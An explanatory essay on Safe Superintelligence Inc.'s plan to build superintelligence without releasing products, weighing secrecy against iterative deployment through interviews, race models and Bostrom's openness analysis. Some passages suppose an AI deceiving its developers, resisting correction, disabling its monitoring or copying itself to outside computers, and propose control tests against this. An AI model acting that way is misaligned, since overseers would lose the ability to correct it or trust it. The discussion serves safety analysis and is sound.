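# Can a lab go straight to superintelligence, without products, and release it alone?

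## Safe Superintelligence Inc. and the question its plan raises

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence (AI) company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, including mathematics, law and engineering. A chess program does not qualify, because it beats humans only at chess. OpenAI, Anthropic and other large AI developers sell access to their models, and the income helps to pay for new ones. SSI's founders announced that they would sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

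The announcement drew attention mainly because of Sutskever. He co-wrote AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current wave of AI, and he co-founded OpenAI, where he was chief scientist. In November 2023 he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. He changed his mind within days, and in May 2024 he left the company. Gross had led AI projects at Apple, and Levy had been a researcher at OpenAI.

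### What the founders promised

In their statement of June 19, 2024, the founders called SSI a "straight-shot" lab with "one goal and one product". A *straight shot* means building superintelligence without selling or releasing weaker systems on the way. The founders argued that without product cycles, commercial pressure could not hurry the work, and SSI could "scale in peace". Sutskever explained his reasons more fully in later interviews.

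The founders also promised to raise capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead", but they did not explain how anyone would measure that. Readers questioned the phrase online. One pointed out that it could describe a company that does the bare minimum society would tolerate, or a very different one that waits until independent experts put the odds of controlling a superintelligence at 90%. In Reuters' *Ilya Sutskever on how AI will change and his new startup* (2024), a September interview, Sutskever still offered no test and said that working out the right steps and tests would take a lot of research.

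In the first interview, with Bloomberg in June 2024, Sutskever said that SSI's first product would be the superintelligence and that the company would do nothing else until then. By "safe" he meant "safe like nuclear safety", GZERO Media reported, not the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. The Information quoted Gross as saying that, of all the problems SSI faced, "raising capital is not going to be one of them".

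By September, the founders' plan was already looser than their slogan, well before Sutskever voiced doubts about it in late 2025. When Reuters asked Sutskever whether SSI would release an AI as smart as humans before it had a superintelligence, he did not rule it out. He said the world would have changed so much by then that he could not give a definitive plan, and that the choice "may not just be up to what we decide". In the Reuters report that Business Day (2024) carried, Gross spoke of "a couple of years" of research and development before bringing the product to market.

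### Money, staff and chips

SSI had ten employees when it raised its first $1 billion in September 2024. Sources close to the deal put the company's value at $5 billion, according to Business Day. SSI is an ordinary for-profit company, without a nonprofit board like the one that was able to remove Altman at OpenAI.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*, reported in February 2025 that SSI was raising more than $1 billion in its next round, at a valuation above $30 billion. The round closed in April at $2 billion, led by the investment firm Greenoaks, and valued SSI at $32 billion. SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, without a product or revenue. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported, citing a source, that Alphabet and Nvidia had also invested. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind,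 one of SSI's largest rivals.

Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025, and SSI refused, according to the timeline in FutureSearch's forecast *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). Gross, the chief executive, left for Meta's new superintelligence lab. Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president. Gross had been the founder in charge of computing power and fundraising, the two things a lab without revenue needs most.

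On July 27, 2026, SSI and the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia would make a "substantial investment" in SSI and give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform, and SSI's computing power would grow by an order of magnitude. Before the deal, Nvidia had obtained "rare access" to SSI's secret research. In a post quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said it would increase its compute tenfold within twelve months because "our research is worth scaling".

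Neither company gave a figure for the investment. The usual figure of $5 billion comes from the press. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, attributes it to Bloomberg and the Financial Times, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg only for "multiple billions". Sources also differ on the total raised. SiliconANGLE gives more than $7 billion, citing the data firm PitchBook, while FutureSearch adds up the three rounds and gets about $8 billion, which is easier to check. Safe Superintelligence's staff has grown to about 50.

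The July announcement is also the best recent evidence of SSI's official intentions. It describes the company in the same words as in 2024, including the straight shot and the single product, and it doesn't give a launch date or mention a model for sale. Nvidia's decision to invest billions after seeing SSI's secret research is some evidence that the research is promising, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will need to scale the research.

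### The August 2026 launch reports

A month later much of the technology press expected SSI to release a model within days. The reports had one identifiable source, Gavin Baker, founder of the investment firm Atreides and an investor in SSI. Baker said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to launch its first model in August. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), another Chinese report, published by 机器之心, describes the hints that other people added to his claim. Martin Casado, a partner at SSI's investor Andreessen Horowitz, posted on August 25 that he had just received access to a new model, which would be the year's most important release. He did not name the model or its maker. The same day Andrew Curran, who writes about AI news, passed on a rumour, which he called unverified, that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. Readers combined the two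 posts and concluded that they were about Sutskever's lab.

Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) went further the next day. Unnamed experts told the Israeli newspaper that SSI had already launched the model secretly to people close to Sutskever, and that the model could update its own weights (the numbers that fix how it responds) while reading a document. Today's models hold new material only for the length of a conversation, and Globes explained at some length why solving this would matter a great deal. But the experts were guessing about a model that nobody had publicly tied to SSI, and Sutskever said nothing.

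No launch followed. After finding no model by November 25, FutureSearch cut its estimate of the chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026 from 38% to 3%. By early December, two and a half years after its founding, SSI had still published no model, product or research paper. FutureSearch's most likely outcome, at 40%, is that SSI shows the public nothing through the end of 2028. It gives a research paper or demonstration 30%, and a model that outsiders can use over the internet 24%. These are the judgements of one forecaster, which admits that SSI is hard to forecast. The August episode is a warning about how little outsiders can tell from SSI's silence. Well-connected people misread it, because a lab about to launch can be as quiet as one that is years away.

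### Takeoff, release and the terms for them

Sutskever has since used "superintelligence" in his own sense, to mean a system that can learn any job very fast. Such a system might know no tax law on Monday and practise it competently by Friday. It would not start out better than humans at everything, which is what the word usually means, so a lab could reach his kind first.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A *fast* takeoff lasts months or less. For example, a system might match a good researcher in January and outperform whole institutes by June. A *slow* takeoff lasts years or more, and the same improvement might take a decade. An *intelligence explosion* is a takeoff in which AI does the work of improving AI, and each gain speeds up the next. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes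 half as long as the last. The doublings then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their total never reaches 24 months. In reality some limit, such as the supply of chips, would end this pattern. Most of the argument over takeoff speed is about when that limit arrives.

*Lead time* is the number of months by which the first lab is ahead of the next. If one lab has a model in March that its nearest rival matches in September, the lead time is six months. How much that lead matters depends on the speed of takeoff. Six months is a small edge in a ten-year takeoff, but in a three-month takeoff the leader finishes before the second lab begins. A lead could in principle become so large that its holder can overrule every rival, which is called a *decisive strategic advantage*. A lab would have one if its system could shut down all competing data centres and nobody could do the same in return.

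*Iterative deployment* is the practice of releasing ever stronger systems so that developers and society can learn from each, as OpenAI has done with its GPT models. *Internal deployment* is a lab's use of its own models before or without any release, as when engineers have an unreleased model write code for its successor. A *capability overhang* is ability that exists but that people do not yet use or know about, and that can take effect suddenly. For example, a model on a lab's servers might be able to find flaws in the software of every bank, but this changes nothing until someone gives it the task. In a *single-lab release*, one lab, ahead of all others, makes superintelligence available or known at a time it chooses. SSI would do this if it announced a finished system when no rival was within a year of having its own.

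These terms help distinguish how fast capability grows from how fast outsiders see it grow, which discussions of SSI often confuse. If a lab's systems take five years to go from human level to superintelligence, that is a slow takeoff by the definition above. If the lab releases a model every few months, the public also sees a slow takeoff. If it shows nothing until the end, the public sees five years of progress in a day, and only people inside the lab have had time to test and correct the system. Frequent releases can only partly soften fast growth, because if the whole process takes ten weeks, even a lab that wants to release in steps has time for only one or two releases.

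Labs already routinely have models for a short time before releasing them. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted to assess the model's capabilities. The public at least knew that GPT-5.6 existed, whereas SSI has given outsiders no such notice of anything. FutureSearch expects SSI to match the leading labs' best models around June 2030 and to show the public nothing before then, so the world would learn of its model through leaks and expert assessments. A straight shot to superintelligence therefore doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, but it can make a slow one look fast to outsiders.

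### The puzzle

When SSI published its statement, one reader on an online forum about AI risk called the plan baffling. The reader reasoned that if SSI was not going to release any commercial product on the way, its founders must believe they could reach superintelligence before DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while also doing more work on safety. They would have to do both with less money and fewer people, against competitors with a head start. Each goal seems hard enough alone, and the two conflict, since the larger labs can use the time SSI spends on safety to get further ahead.

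Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence*, published on the day of the announcement, raised the same puzzle in terms of money. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $100 million. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected models that cost $1 billion that year and $10 billion the next, and a common guess for the computing cluster behind human-level AI was $100 billion or more. The newsletter reasoned that no investor would provide $100 billion without the prospect of a product, so Sutskever must think that better algorithms would allow superintelligence to be built for perhaps $10 billion. It also considered two less likely explanations, government money or a technology giant "like Apple or Nvidia" as patron. Two years later Nvidia did become a patron, but it provided billions rather than a hundred billion, and SSI's total is now not far short of the newsletter's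 $10 billion. Levy's comment on the deal also fits the explanation that better algorithms would lower the cost. In a post that Dina quoted, he wrote that deep learning happens "when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled).

The puzzle is really three questions, and a yes to one does not bring the others with it.

To reach superintelligence first, SSI would need either a method that the larger labs lack and cannot quickly copy, or a takeoff so fast that a short lead is enough. FutureSearch's date of 2030 is for SSI catching up with the leading labs, and a lab that has only caught up cannot carry out a single-lab release.

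SSI may not be able to hold back until its superintelligence is finished. Staff can leave, as Gross did, and investors can lose patience. Globes wrote in August that some investors were already thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Rivals may also react to SSI's approach. One of the forum's readers welcomed its lack of products because it would make the race between labs less intense, but another replied that competitors might grow more anxious if they feared that SSI was secretly ahead. Even if SSI does hold back, it could cause other problems by building up a capability overhang.

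Under SSI's plan, nobody outside the company would have used an earlier version of the system before its release. Customers, governments and rival labs would all get it at once, and the people who built it would be the ones claiming it was safe. Several of the readers in 2024 were more troubled by this than by the money. They would not trust Sutskever, or any one person, to be the final judge, and one asked for a panel of independent experts to approve the safety plan before SSI built anything dangerous. SSI has not publicly committed to such a review.

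## The case for going straight to superintelligence

People who favour a straight shot give three reasons. First, a lab with nothing to sell can take the time that safety needs. Second, rivals have less to catch up with if the lab keeps quiet about its progress. Third, careless people can't copy methods that the lab keeps secret. These reasons are independent, and they support different policies. The third, for example, supports keeping methods secret, which a lab can do while selling products.

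### Escaping the rat race

In a November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why it might be better to build superintelligence directly, when other labs release weaker systems so that the public can prepare. Sutskever answered that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. He thought it was nice to be able to "just focus on the research and come out only when we are ready".

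Sutskever did not list the trade-offs, but some come up elsewhere in the interview. A company with a product needs engineers and salespeople, and its researchers spend much of their effort on product features. It also wants each new model to do well on public tests at launch. Sutskever suspected that researchers therefore build training exercises that resemble the tests, perhaps without meaning to. That would help explain why the models of 2025 passed hard tests but made elementary mistakes. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. A lab with no product to launch does not have this reason to train its models for the tests.

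The same pressure affects safety testing. Suppose a lab finishes a model in March, and its safety team wants three months to investigate some odd behaviour. If a rival launches in April, the lab loses customers every week it keeps testing, and those customers' payments fund its next model. Safe Superintelligence would lose no customers by waiting, and its founders chose their business model to avoid this pressure.

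But investors can hurry a lab too, and Globes reported that some of SSI's may already be doing so. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself", and investors may not wait indefinitely for that. Money can also draw staff away. Sutskever said that he turned down Meta's offer but Gross "in some sense said yes", which gave Gross a lot of money he could use at once. Sutskever added that nobody else from SSI went to Meta.

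The best reply is that a lab can satisfy investors without releasing anything, whereas customers want something they can use. SSI's backers knew it had no product when they bought shares, and SSI can show them progress in private, as it did with Nvidia before the July 2026 deal. This reply seems right about day-to-day pressure, and it makes insulation the best of the three arguments.

Going straight to superintelligence doesn't remove the pressure to be first, though. SSI's founders promised to raise capabilities "as fast as possible". If they come to believe that a less careful lab is about to build superintelligence, they will have a reason to cut their tests short, even without customers. That pressure would be greatest near the end, when the tests matter most. Sutskever has come to see more value in early releases, and when Patel asked whether the straight shot was still the plan, he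 answered only "maybe".

### Giving rivals less to chase

Competitors learn from a new product that something can be done. Patel asked what would happen if one lab found out how to build a system that learns as well as a person. Sutskever expected that its release would not make the method clear, but that rivals would see that "something different is possible, and that is information" and try to work out how it was done. With earlier advances, too, one company made a breakthrough, the others scrambled to produce something similar, and competition pushed prices down.

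Sutskever's prediction about how the market would behave is easy to turn into a defence of silence, though he did not offer it as one. If a launch sets off a scramble and helps every lab in the field raise money, a lab that launches nothing contributes less to the race.

SSI's silence probably does little to slow the race for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models whether or not SSI does, so SSI hides little that they have not already shown. Its silence would matter much more if it had a breakthrough that nobody else had. Staying silent also doesn't keep capital out of the race, since SSI has raised billions without a product.

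A lab's silence can also alarm its rivals. During the rumours of August 2026, Globes reported a post by a senior AI researcher at the University of Toronto about a model from an unnamed, secretive company. The model supposedly knew everything he had written in the last 15 years. "How did they do it?" he asked. A competitor who believed this was SSI's model would have had a reason to hurry, and no product to examine to check whether the fear was justified. We don't know whether any lab did speed up. Secrecy may also do slower damage. The encyclopedia entry *AI race* warns that if labs come to think it is safer to share nothing, a culture of secrecy could stop rival teams from building trust.

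*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can improve their chances by skimping on safety. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, more teams and more enmity between them could raise the danger of disaster. Surprisingly, the danger was also greater when the teams knew more about one another's capabilities, or about their own. This favours secrecy, though the three researchers cautioned that more realistic models might not support the result.

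*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a later model with more mixed results. It compares races in which nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Public knowledge can encourage or discourage safety testing, depending on how far apart the teams are. Suppose two labs would each like to spend a year on safety tests. If they learn that one is ten months ahead, the leader can test for nine months and still finish first, and the other lab gains little by skipping tests. But if they learn that they are a week apart, each is tempted to drop its tests.

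Which of these effects is larger depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when the race is highly decisive, but it does more good than harm in less decisive races.

The argument for silence depends partly on the speed of takeoff. In a fast takeoff, a lead of a few weeks might decide the race, and SSI would benefit from hiding its progress. In a slow one, rivals might compete less if they could see that SSI was far behind or far ahead. Sutskever's expectations are closer to the slow case. He told Patel that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time, and that companies would then specialise in different kinds of work. If he is right, this argument gives his company little reason to be silent. The models do not quite fit SSI, though, because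 it can study its rivals' products but has none for them to study.

SSI could reassure its rivals without selling products. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a trusted neutral third party could monitor progress at different organisations and help them coordinate at key points. Such a monitor could tell other labs that SSI was not about to reach superintelligence, without revealing its methods. This is a good answer to the charge that secrecy breeds suspicion, but only if the lab accepts a monitor. SSI has announced no such arrangement.

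### Keeping methods from the careless

The third argument is older than SSI. When OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015, Altman said that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone". He and Elon Musk, his co-chair, thought that many AIs, spread among many people, would keep each other in check, but that nothing would stop a single all-powerful AI if it went wrong.

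Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected within days. His Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing because he wants only to finish first. This gives Dr. Amoral the advantage, so Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and his team gets well ahead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless with a large enough computer, can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

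Alexander's argument depends on two assumptions. The first is a *hard takeoff*, his term for very fast progress in AI, in which an AI might be as clever as a cow on January 1 and start building a ring around the sun a month later. He thought this plausible because evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but hominids then took only tens of thousands of years to get to nuclear weapons. The second is that control is difficult. When Google Maps sends drivers off a cliff, Google corrects the program, but an AI more powerful than its makers might resist correction. Its makers would have to find its faults while it was still weak, and a hard takeoff leaves little time for that. Alexander accepted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness has a real benefit, because nobody can gain too much power by being the only one with an AI.

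The essay reached OpenAI's founders. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, linked to it in an email and asked for counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails, an archive of technology executives' correspondence, has published the thread. In his response of January 2, 2016, Sutskever largely agreed with Alexander. He wrote that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI takes more work to build than unsafe AI, a lab that publishes everything helps "someone unscrupulous" with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He thought everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

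OpenAI (2024) published the email that March, while fighting a lawsuit by Musk, to show that he had never expected it to give away its most advanced AI. Musk had replied "Yup" to the email. The main text of the post, which lists Sutskever among its authors, leaves out the sentence about a hard takeoff. It also leaves out Sutskever's remark, quoted in full by Willison (2024), that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term "for recruitment purposes". His reason for becoming less open later was safety.

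The email is a case for withholding research, which is narrower than SSI's plan. OpenAI now withholds much of its research while selling access to its models to millions of people. The case for a straight shot also needs the premise that releasing the models is dangerous. Keeping a model private does prevent some harm, because criminals cannot misuse a model they cannot reach and rivals cannot train their own systems on its answers. But a company can limit both problems by restricting who uses a model and for what. The email contains no reason to hide that a system exists or what it can do.

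Alexander has since withdrawn part of his objection and is now neutral on whether companies should publish their models. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he explains that the early critics of OpenAI did not yet know how much computing power AI would need. They imagined that leaked algorithms could turn anyone into a leading lab. Today someone who downloads an open model can use it but not improve on it, and the best open models are about six months behind the best closed ones.

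SSI's strategy may bring the old danger back. Its founders are betting on a better way for machines to learn, and on needing much less computing power than their rivals. If they are right, the valuable secret is an idea that a researcher could take with them when they leave. Sutskever told Patel that people's ability to learn from so little data points to some principle that machines could use. He said he had opinions about it, but "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". The more SSI's advantage depends on an idea rather than on computers, the stronger its case for secrecy and the more it could lose when an employee leaves.

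### Which kinds of openness tighten a race

Bostrom separates several kinds of openness, which OpenAI's founders and their critics both tended to treat as one thing. He judges each kind mainly by whether it makes the race closer. If every lab has the same algorithms and code, labs differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front.

A close race prevents the leader from pausing. Suppose a method of controlling an AI takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system is finished. A lab with a one-year lead can do that work, but a lab with a one-month lead would lose first place to a less careful competitor. A close race also makes it harder to accept a weaker system for the sake of safety. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a lab with a long lead can choose it and stay ahead. Bostrom also thinks openness may speed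 up AI development as a whole and leave less time to prepare, but he gives this less weight because he expects the speedup to be modest.

| What a lab might share | Bostrom's judgement | What SSI has shared |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Tightens the race; less harmful while advanced AI is far off | Nothing |
| Safety methods and analysis of risks | Good, if it gives away little else | Nothing |
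| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: helps society prepare, but may intensify the race | Almost nothing |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust | A short statement and a few interviews |

Bostrom's analysis supports SSI's silence about its science, because he advises labs to hide their algorithms. But he also advises them to publish their safety research, their goals and the rules by which they govern themselves, and SSI keeps nearly all of that private. Its founders could answer that SSI's safety methods may also be its capability methods, so they cannot publish one without the other. That is possible, and Bostrom makes an exception for such cases, but it doesn't explain why SSI has said so little about how it will make decisions.

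Bostrom's paper also bears on Sutskever's 2016 plan to start open and close up later. Bostrom thinks such a plan could combine the early benefits of openness with the later benefits of secrecy. But if a lab can close whenever it likes, nobody can treat its early openness as a promise to share advanced AI.

Secrecy also puts small labs at a disadvantage, which Bostrom illustrates with a simple formula. Suppose superintelligence needs *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. After *y* years, a closed group of *n* researchers has found a particular idea with probability 1 − e^(−*rny*), and all *k* ideas with that probability raised to the power *k*. If a small lab has a 50% chance of finding each idea in time, a lab four times as large has a chance of about 94%. Those are also their chances of reaching superintelligence if it needs only one idea. If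 it needs five, the small lab's chance falls to 3% and the large lab's to 72%.

Bostrom calls this model too simple to be realistic. It treats all researchers as equally good, which SSI's investors clearly do not believe. Still, when labs stop sharing ideas, each has to find every missing idea itself, which favours large labs. A small, secretive lab needs few ideas to be missing. It also has to hire well, but Bostrom notes that many of the best young researchers want to publish to build their reputations.

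### A promise that nobody can check

All three arguments assume that the lab going straight to superintelligence is careful. If Dr. Amoral escapes the market and hides his methods, the same advantages make things worse. The main evidence that SSI is careful is its founders' pledge that safety "always remains ahead", which includes no measure of safety and no outside judge.

Nobody can measure whether safety is ahead of capability, because the two have no common scale. Researchers can count how many problems a model solves, but they have no comparable score for whether a system smarter than its makers will behave well when they can no longer correct it. Bostrom points out that developers can fool themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get less objective feedback about safety. He adds in a note that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic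 and safety-minded whether or not they are.

Outsiders can remedy this, but secrecy keeps them away. Andy Konwinski makes this objection in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026): "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He wants more of the best researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, but fears that they can get access to the most advanced systems only by joining a few secretive labs.

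SSI's idea of safety has also changed. In 2024 Sutskever compared it to nuclear safety. A year later he told Patel that companies should aspire to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not put humans first. Sutskever conceded that his criterion might not be the best one. He also said it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, but he was not sure how. Until SSI settles what it means by safe, it cannot show that its safety work is ahead of its capabilities.

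Sutskever's theory of why alignment is hard offers the best defence of the pledge. He thinks today's models *generalise* badly, meaning they apply what they have learned to new situations less well than people do. This makes them slow to learn a job, and it may also make their grasp of human values fragile. If one discovery fixed both faults, the same work would make a lab's AI more capable and safer. SSI's founders do say they approach safety and capabilities "in tandem". The theory is reasonable but unproven. Even if it is correct, safety would at best keep pace with capability, and a system that understands human values very well may still not act on them.

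Outsiders could check the pledge only if SSI first wrote down what its systems must never do, such as deceiving their overseers or copying themselves to outside computers. SSI would then have to set tests in advance, with harder ones for more capable systems, and say what it will do if a system fails. For example, SSI could promise that before it lets any model run AI research for a week without supervision, an outside team will spend two months trying to make that model disable its monitoring. If the team succeeded even once, SSI would stop training larger models until it had found the cause and a second team had failed to get the same result.

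The rules would have to cover training and internal deployment, because a company with no products has no earlier release at which to apply them. The judges should be people SSI cannot dismiss and who own no shares in it. They would need the right to tell the public if SSI failed a test or changed the rules. SSI could also commit in advance to a minimum period of testing between finishing a superintelligence and using it, whatever its rivals were doing. That would be the hardest promise to keep, and whether SSI kept it would show if insulation had provided the time its defenders claim.

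None of this would require SSI to publish its methods or sell a product. The judges could keep what they saw confidential and report only their results, which would limit what rivals learned about SSI's capabilities. SSI has already opened its guarded research to Nvidia, which was deciding whether to invest, and it could do the same for people whose only job is to look for danger.

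## The case for releasing AI in steps

A lab can also let outsiders check its work by releasing systems to them while the systems are still too weak to do much harm. This approach, called iterative deployment, is the policy of OpenAI and most of its large rivals, and it is the main alternative to a straight shot. Its defenders expect users to find faults that the developers missed, and they expect governments and the public to cope better with a technology they are already familiar with.

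### How OpenAI arrived at the policy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text plausibly for several paragraphs. At first it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions over the following months while it looked for signs of misuse, and released the full model in November. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that the fear was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry", but that it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he called "one of the most important things we've figured out".

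OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but could not undo a stage, because anyone could copy the weights once they were public. It kept the weights of its later flagship models on its own servers and sold access to the models. When users found a fault, OpenAI could correct the model for everyone or withdraw it.

OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) The company wanted to release less powerful systems first, so that it would never have to get a far more powerful one right on the first try. It thought a slow takeoff would be safer than a fast one because developers would have more time to solve problems by experiment. It also wanted public standards for when a lab should stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one from use.

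Some of OpenAI's safety researchers came to think that the releases did more for the business than for safety. Jan Leike and Sutskever had led the team working on the control of superintelligence, and both left in the same week in May 2024. Axios, in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

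Altman restated the policy in broader terms in April 2026. He wrote that society has to "contend with each successive level of AI capability" and that this takes time. He also wrote that, besides releasing AI in steps, OpenAI needs to make its systems safe by technical means, and that labs and governments may at times have to solve a serious problem together before anyone goes further.

### What people learn from early releases

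In the November 2025 interview, Patel told Sutskever that he could not think of any other field of engineering in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. Patel said this was because people flew the planes and ran the software, noticed what failed and fixed it. He did not see why superintelligence would be different.

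The aircraft example is the better of the two, because nobody can overlook a crash and investigators can usually work out its cause. Security flaws in software can go unnoticed for decades, as Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security. It found another, 16 years old, in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux itself, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Millions of people had used this software without exposing the flaws, because ordinary use does not trigger them and attackers have to search for them.

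A superintelligence could have some faults that show up in ordinary use and others that don't. Patients and doctors will notice if it gives bad medical advice, but years of satisfied customers are no evidence that it won't deceive its developers once it has enough power to get away with it.

Releases also give institutions time to prepare. Altman's example is a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. No lab can deal with that danger alone, he argued, so society needs defences that work against any pathogen. Those would take years to build, and governments are more likely to start if a weaker model has already alarmed them. If a lab goes straight to superintelligence, governments may learn of the danger on the day of release. The lab could warn them privately beforehand, but they would have to take its word for what the system could do.

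Sutskever came to think his own field had the same difficulty. He told Patel that an essay about future AI may be interesting, but seeing an AI do what it describes is "incomparable". He compared reading such an essay to talking about being old and frail, which gives a young person only a faint idea of what it is like. He thought even most people who work on AI cannot really imagine a much more powerful system, because it is too different from what they see every day, and he concluded that "you've got to be showing the thing".

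On this basis, he predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would start to cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and the labs would become "much more paranoid". He thought the labs were relaxed in 2025 because their models still made silly mistakes and so did not feel powerful.

One danger of releasing AI in steps is that people get used to each new model. When Patel said how normal the slow takeoff felt, Sutskever agreed that "we get used to things pretty fast". But he thought this was partly because most people had so far seen AI as investment figures in the news. He expected them to feel its effects strongly once it spread through the economy.

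### What Sutskever changed his mind about

Sutskever gave two reasons why SSI might abandon the straight shot, which he now described as a "maybe". Superintelligence might take a long time, and he saw a lot of value in the most powerful AI "being out there impacting the world". He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman was 5 to 20 years away. If it took 20 years, SSI would have to rely on its investors' money until 2045.

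Later in the interview he said that his thinking had changed over the past year, and that he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". He said only that this "may" affect SSI's plans.

He also now imagined that even if SSI took the straight shot and released nothing before superintelligence, it would release the superintelligence gradually. "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan," he said, and the question was what to release first. His answer was a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who is eager to work but does not know very much. SSI would send it out to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would learn the job by trial and error.

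Sutskever's gradualism is only a partial concession to OpenAI's policy of releasing weak systems before strong ones. SSI could follow it and still keep its work private until it had built its fast learner. It might then let ten hospitals use the learner in the first month and a thousand in the second. The hospitals would see its skills grow, but nobody outside SSI would have experience with a less capable version. Only Sutskever's remark about deploying AI "in advance" suggests earlier releases.

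Much of the 2024 plan is therefore still possible. SSI can keep its researchers out of the market, and its first release can still be a superintelligence in Sutskever's sense. The company's official wording had not changed by July 2026. But the founders had promised a safe superintelligence as their one product, and a system that keeps learning after release will differ from the one SSI tested. Tests before release would reveal little about how the system will behave after a year as a bond trader or a virologist. SSI would have to keep testing it at work and be ready to withdraw it, as its rivals do with their products.

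Patel pointed out that a gradual release might not stay gradual. Copies of the learner could take many different jobs at once and pool what they learned, which people cannot do. A single model might soon be able to do every job in the economy, even if it never worked on improving its own design. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible, but thought its speed was hard to predict because the world is big and parts of it move slowly. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. If so, SSI would face strong pressure to add copies faster than anyone could study their effects.

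### Chosen users first

By 2026 the strongest models could do enough damage that a public release was no longer a small step. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, nearly all without human help, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could use such a model to break into banks and hospitals, but the people who maintain the software could use it to fix the same flaws first.

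Anthropic therefore gave the maintainers access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million worth of free use. It wanted to give defenders "a head start", and Nolan (2026) reported that it feared an increase in large AI-driven cyberattacks that year. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison supported the restriction in a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

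Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2. It then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected many other companies to have equally strong models within 6 to 12 months, and the partners were already finding flaws much faster than anyone could verify and fix them.

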